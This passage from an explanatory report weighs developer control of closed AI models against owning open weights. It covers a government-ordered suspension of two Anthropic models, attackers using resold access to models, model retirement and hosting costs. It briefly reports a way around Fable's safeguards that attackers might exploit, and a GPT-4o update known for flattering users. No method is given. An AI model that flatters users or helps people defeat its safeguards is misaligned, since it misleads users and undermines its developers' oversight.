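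### A government order to withdraw two models

Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that in May the Pentagon argued it couldn't rely on Anthropic because the company might "pull the plug" over its views. A month later, another part of the government caused Anthropic to cut off its customers.

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own staff, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. The company believed officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It considered the weakness minor and said other public models could do the same things. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through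 a fair and transparent process set out in law.

If the danger had been serious, the order would have been a very effective safeguard. No government could have done the same to GLM-5.2. But customers who had done nothing wrong lost both models without warning, and foreign customers had no say in the decision. Some customers evidently had access to Fable again by mid-July, because Hugging Face tried to use it.

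Monitoring also reduces customers' privacy. Anthropic keeps their Fable data for 30 days so that it can investigate attempts to defeat the safeguards, and it admits that this policy has drawbacks for its relationship with them. A hospital or law firm may prefer a weaker model if using it leaves no records elsewhere.

### Attackers use both routes

In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre found that attackers were using both cheap open models and illicitly resold access to models. Victims may not know which of these an attacker is using. Before OpenAI came forward in July, Hugging Face could not tell whether its intruder was using a hosted model whose safeguards had been defeated or an open model without restrictions.

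Resold access weakens a closed developer's control. The developer can suspend an account, but the person using it may not be the one who opened it. If the reseller has other accounts, the attacker can regain access the same day. Charging a fee doesn't help much either, since the attacker pays the reseller and the developer may even earn money from the account.

Paid access still provides some protection. The developer's filters still screen requests from resold accounts, and the developer can look for suspicious patterns across many accounts. Some attackers buy illicit access even though they could download a model, which suggests that open models do not yet fully replace closed ones for these attackers. They may want a stronger model, or they may not want to run one themselves.

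However, if closed developers shut down every reseller, some of these attackers would switch to open models. If governments banned new open releases, attackers could still use the resellers and the models they already have. Ordinary security work helps against attackers using either open or closed models. After the July breach, for example, Hugging Face fixed the flaws that had let the intruder in and replaced the affected credentials.

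### Dependence on a few sellers

A developer's power to raise prices or withdraw a model matters more if its customers have few alternatives. The World Economic Forum article cites an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that three providers handle about 88% of API use in American companies' working products. Neither source is disinterested, since Menlo has invested in Anthropic and the article was written by an employee of a company that competes with closed developers.

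The estimate could be quite far off without changing the conclusion. Competition authorities often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if this total exceeds 1,800. Three companies splitting 88% equally would contribute about 2,580, and any unequal split would contribute more. With an equal split, their combined share would have to be below about 73% to contribute less than 1,800.

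This measure covers only paid API use, and a concentrated market doesn't prove that customers can't switch. Many businesses could move from Claude to GPT or Gemini in a few weeks if their software doesn't depend on one model's specific behaviour. But if they move to another closed service, a different company can make the same kinds of decisions about the model they use. With an open-weight model, customers can keep the model and change the host, unless a licence like Kimi K3's prevents the new host from selling access to it.

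### When a developer retires a model

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it introduced GPT-5. Many users protested, some because they had become attached to the older model's manner. Within days, OpenAI brought it back for paying subscribers. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

Subscribers got the model back first because they were paying, but revenue from a small group of them probably couldn't justify the chips and staff needed to keep it running indefinitely. Closed developers also have less reason to keep old models available if most customers will move to the new one. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, but this doesn't oblige it to keep offering them.

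Retiring a closed model can make people safer because it removes the model's known faults from the developer's service. One update to GPT-4o was notorious for flattery, and the users who miss a model most may include those who had come to depend on it. An old open-weight model can remain in use, with its faults, for as long as someone keeps a copy.

The loss is harder to justify when a scientist has used the closed model in an experiment, because nobody else can repeat the experiment exactly once the model is gone. A company that has spent months checking a model for use in medical records has a similar problem, because it must check the replacement too.

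### The cost of running the weights

Control over a downloaded model depends on being able to run it. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, according to Forkast. Brookings reports that Hugging Face used a version compressed by Nvidia. At four bits per parameter, the model would take up about 372 gigabytes and fit on a server with eight chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

If each chip costs $2 an hour to rent, the server costs $16 an hour, or about $140,000 a year. The table compares this with the average API prices that Nagle and Yue found in 2025.

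| Alternative | Price per million tokens | Daily use at which the server costs the same |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model through an API | $1.86 | About 206 million tokens |
| Open model through a host | $0.23 | About 1.7 billion tokens |

Few organisations need 1.7 billion tokens a day, and one such server may not be able to process that many. GLM-5.2 costs more than the average open model, which would lower the second figure. But the calculation leaves out staff, and one engineer to look after the server could easily double its cost. Brookings argues that open models can be much cheaper over the longer term. This is plausible for heavy users or for tasks a smaller model can do, but most customers who only want to save money are better off paying a host.

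Short-term control costs much less. The same server would cost $384 for a full day, and Hugging Face needed only hours for its analysis. It advises other defenders to choose and check a model before an attack, so that they don't have to learn how to run one during an emergency.

### Which users need which kind of control?

A small business is usually better off leaving control of the model to a closed developer. It gets corrections and filters without hiring anyone, and Brookings points out that closed providers have a strong incentive to keep their products up to date. Someone who needs a model to keep working during a dispute, an emergency or an internet outage has more reason to hold a copy of the weights.

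| User | More valuable control | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Small business with a customer chatbot | The developer's | It can't maintain its own filters |
| Teenager using a chatbot at home | The developer's | The host can notice danger and respond |
| Cybersecurity team | Its own, at least in reserve | Filters may block urgent work |
| Hospital with its own technical staff | Its own | Patients' records stay on its machines |
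| Scientist repeating an experiment | Their own | The model must not change |
| Maker of drones or cars | Its own | The model must respond quickly and work offline |

This table omits people an attacker might harm because they aren't users of the model. They benefit when a developer can close an attacker's account, but also when their hospital or bank can investigate an attack without asking a developer's permission.

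An organisation can use a closed service for everyday work and keep an open model for emergencies. The 372-gigabyte file fits on an ordinary hard drive, so the organisation can store the weights for very little and rent chips only when it needs them.
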